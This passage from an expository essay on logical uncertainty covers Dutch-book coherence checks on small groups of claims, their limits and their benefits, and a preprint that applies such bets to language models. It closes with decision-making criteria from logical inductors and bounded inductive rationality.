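over all possible combinations of truth values wᵢ.

The largest profit that a one-share bet can guarantee is also the distance from coherence, which is the smallest d such that moving each price by at most d can make the prices coherent. The guaranteed profit is at most d because no bet guarantees a profit at coherent prices, and moving every price by at most d adds at most d to the profit of a one-share bet. A minimax theorem shows that it is also at least d. Dragonevskiy applies this known result separately to each group of at most k related claims.

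Suppose the claims "A differs from B", "B differs from C" and "A differs from C" are each priced at one dollar, where A, B and C are sentences that differ if one is true and the other false. Any two of these claims can be true together, so no bet on only two of them guarantees a profit. But all three can't be true, because there are only two truth values and at least two of the sentences must share one. Someone who sells one share of each claim therefore earns 3 dollars and pays out at most 2. If they instead sell a third of a share of each, for one share in total, the guaranteed profit is 1/3 of a dollar. Lowering each price by the same amount, to 2/3 of a dollar, makes the prices coherent.

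For any fixed k, the number of groups of k claims grows only polynomially with the number of claims. A thousand claims have about 166 million groups of three, each with at most eight combinations of truth values, whereas all thousand together may have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A program can therefore check the small groups in polynomial time, even though checking full coherence is NP-complete. This assumes that the program can quickly tell which combinations are possible within a group, which is easy for short claims or claims built from a known template, but not always for long formulas.

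For any choice of k, some errors go undetected. Suppose 101 statements are arranged in a ring, and each of 101 claims says that one statement differs in truth value from the next. Any 100 of these claims can be true together, but all 101 cannot, because the ring has an odd number of statements. If a share that pays a dollar when its claim is true sells for a dollar, the only way to guarantee a profit is to sell shares in all 101 claims, which earns at least about one cent per share.

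The hidden error can be much larger. Suppose we pick many random pairs from a huge number of statements and claim that the two statements in each pair have opposite truth values, with a few thousand claims about each statement. We then drop the few claims that complete a cycle of k or fewer claims. Any k of the remaining claims can be true together, so if every claim costs a dollar, checking k claims at a time finds no error. But with so many random pairs, almost certainly no assignment of truth values makes much more than half of the claims true. Selling equal amounts of all of them then guarantees a profit of nearly 50 cents per share.

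Still, correcting the errors that a small-group check does find improves accuracy immediately. Let K be the set of price lists that pass the check, and move the prices q to the nearest point q′ in K, measured by ordinary distance. For every possible combination of truth values w,

|q′ − w|² ≤ |q − w|² − |q − q′|².

The total squared error therefore falls whatever the truth turns out to be. In the example with A, B and C, the check for groups of three moves each price from 1 to 2/3. If two of the claims are true, the total squared error falls from 1 to 2/3, and if none is true, it falls from 3 to 4/3. Unlike the theorems on timely learning, this guarantee applies on the day the reasoner makes the correction. But it covers only the total error. When two of the claims are true, the correction moves their prices further from the truth.

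Small-group checks achieve rather little on the test sentences. With "A or B" as an axiom, a check of pairs ensures that the two prices add up to at least a dollar. For the late digit of π, suppose a share in each of the ten possible values costs 9 cents. Buying all ten for 90 cents guarantees a dollar, but checking only nine of them does not reveal the error. Even a check of all ten allows the lopsided probabilities that Hacking's weakened rule permits, because it does not take into account how often earlier digits were 7s. A check of Con(PA) alone allows any price.

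### Small-group bets against language models

In a September 2026 preprint that has had no outside peer review, Dragonevskiy tried such bets on four language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit stake, below the 0.05 threshold that Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. A later exploratory analysis found larger errors when the models answered the same question in two formats, yes or no in Russian and true or false in English. Buying in one format and selling in the other guaranteed an average profit of 0.15 against the smallest model (a gap of about 30 percentage points) and 0.064 against the largest. Because the analysis was exploratory, these figures need a fresh test. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also uses Dutch books to test language models, and compares probabilities stated in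 separate chats with those stated in a single chat.

A low guaranteed profit against a model doesn't show that its probabilities are informative. Dragonevskiy found that the largest model expressed near-certainty about nearly everything, so some of its apparent coherence may be indiscriminate confidence. When he trained the smallest model to avoid losing bets, it could end up giving every claim probability 1/2, which is coherent for a claim and its negation but useless. Adding a reward for accuracy on the claims in the bets largely prevented this.

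### From probabilities to choices

A logical inductor only produces prices. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we can't direct their algorithm to focus on Goldbach's conjecture, and that it can't work out which calculation is worth doing next. Savage's question about the effort thinking takes therefore remains open. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that uses a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be related, and chooses when to train it further, but they describe this idea as speculative.

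Using the prices to choose an action raises another difficulty. Suppose a reasoner can take either 5 or 10 dollars each day, and estimates what she would receive if she took each. If she is a deterministic program, PA proves which option she takes. If she always takes the 5 dollars, the price of "I take the 10 dollars" approaches 0. Her estimate for that option then depends on a ratio of two prices that both approach 0, and it may stay at one dollar forever. A trader with a better estimate can't profit by correcting hers, because a bet conditional on her taking the 10 dollars never takes effect. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that a logical inductor gives reasonable answers about suppositions that its theory refutes.

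Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), make the choice itself the subject of the criterion. Their reasoner faces a series of decisions. Each time she picks an option, states how much reward she expects, and then receives the reward. Hypotheses take the place of traders. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward for it. The reasoner has to meet two conditions:

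- In the long run, her estimates must not exceed her rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate infinitely often, she must have tested it by following its advice, and its rewards in those tests must have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

This applies to the reasoner who always takes 5 dollars. One hypothesis recommends the other option and promises 10 dollars, which is more than she expects, so she has to test it. She gets 10 dollars every time she does, so she can never reject the hypothesis. From some day on, her estimate must therefore be at least 10 dollars. Since her estimates can't be too high on average, she must also take the 10 dollars on all but a vanishing share of days. She learns this by trying the option, without having to estimate the reward for an action she won't actually take.

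Such a reasoner can be built with an auction in which hypotheses bid for the right to make the decision, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer also prove that the reasoner learns to value unpredictable gambles at their average reward. If nobody can efficiently predict certain late digits of π, for example, the reasoner learns that a ticket paying a dollar when the digit is 7 is worth about 10 cents. But both conditions that define the reasoner concern the long run, so it may still choose badly on any finite number of days.
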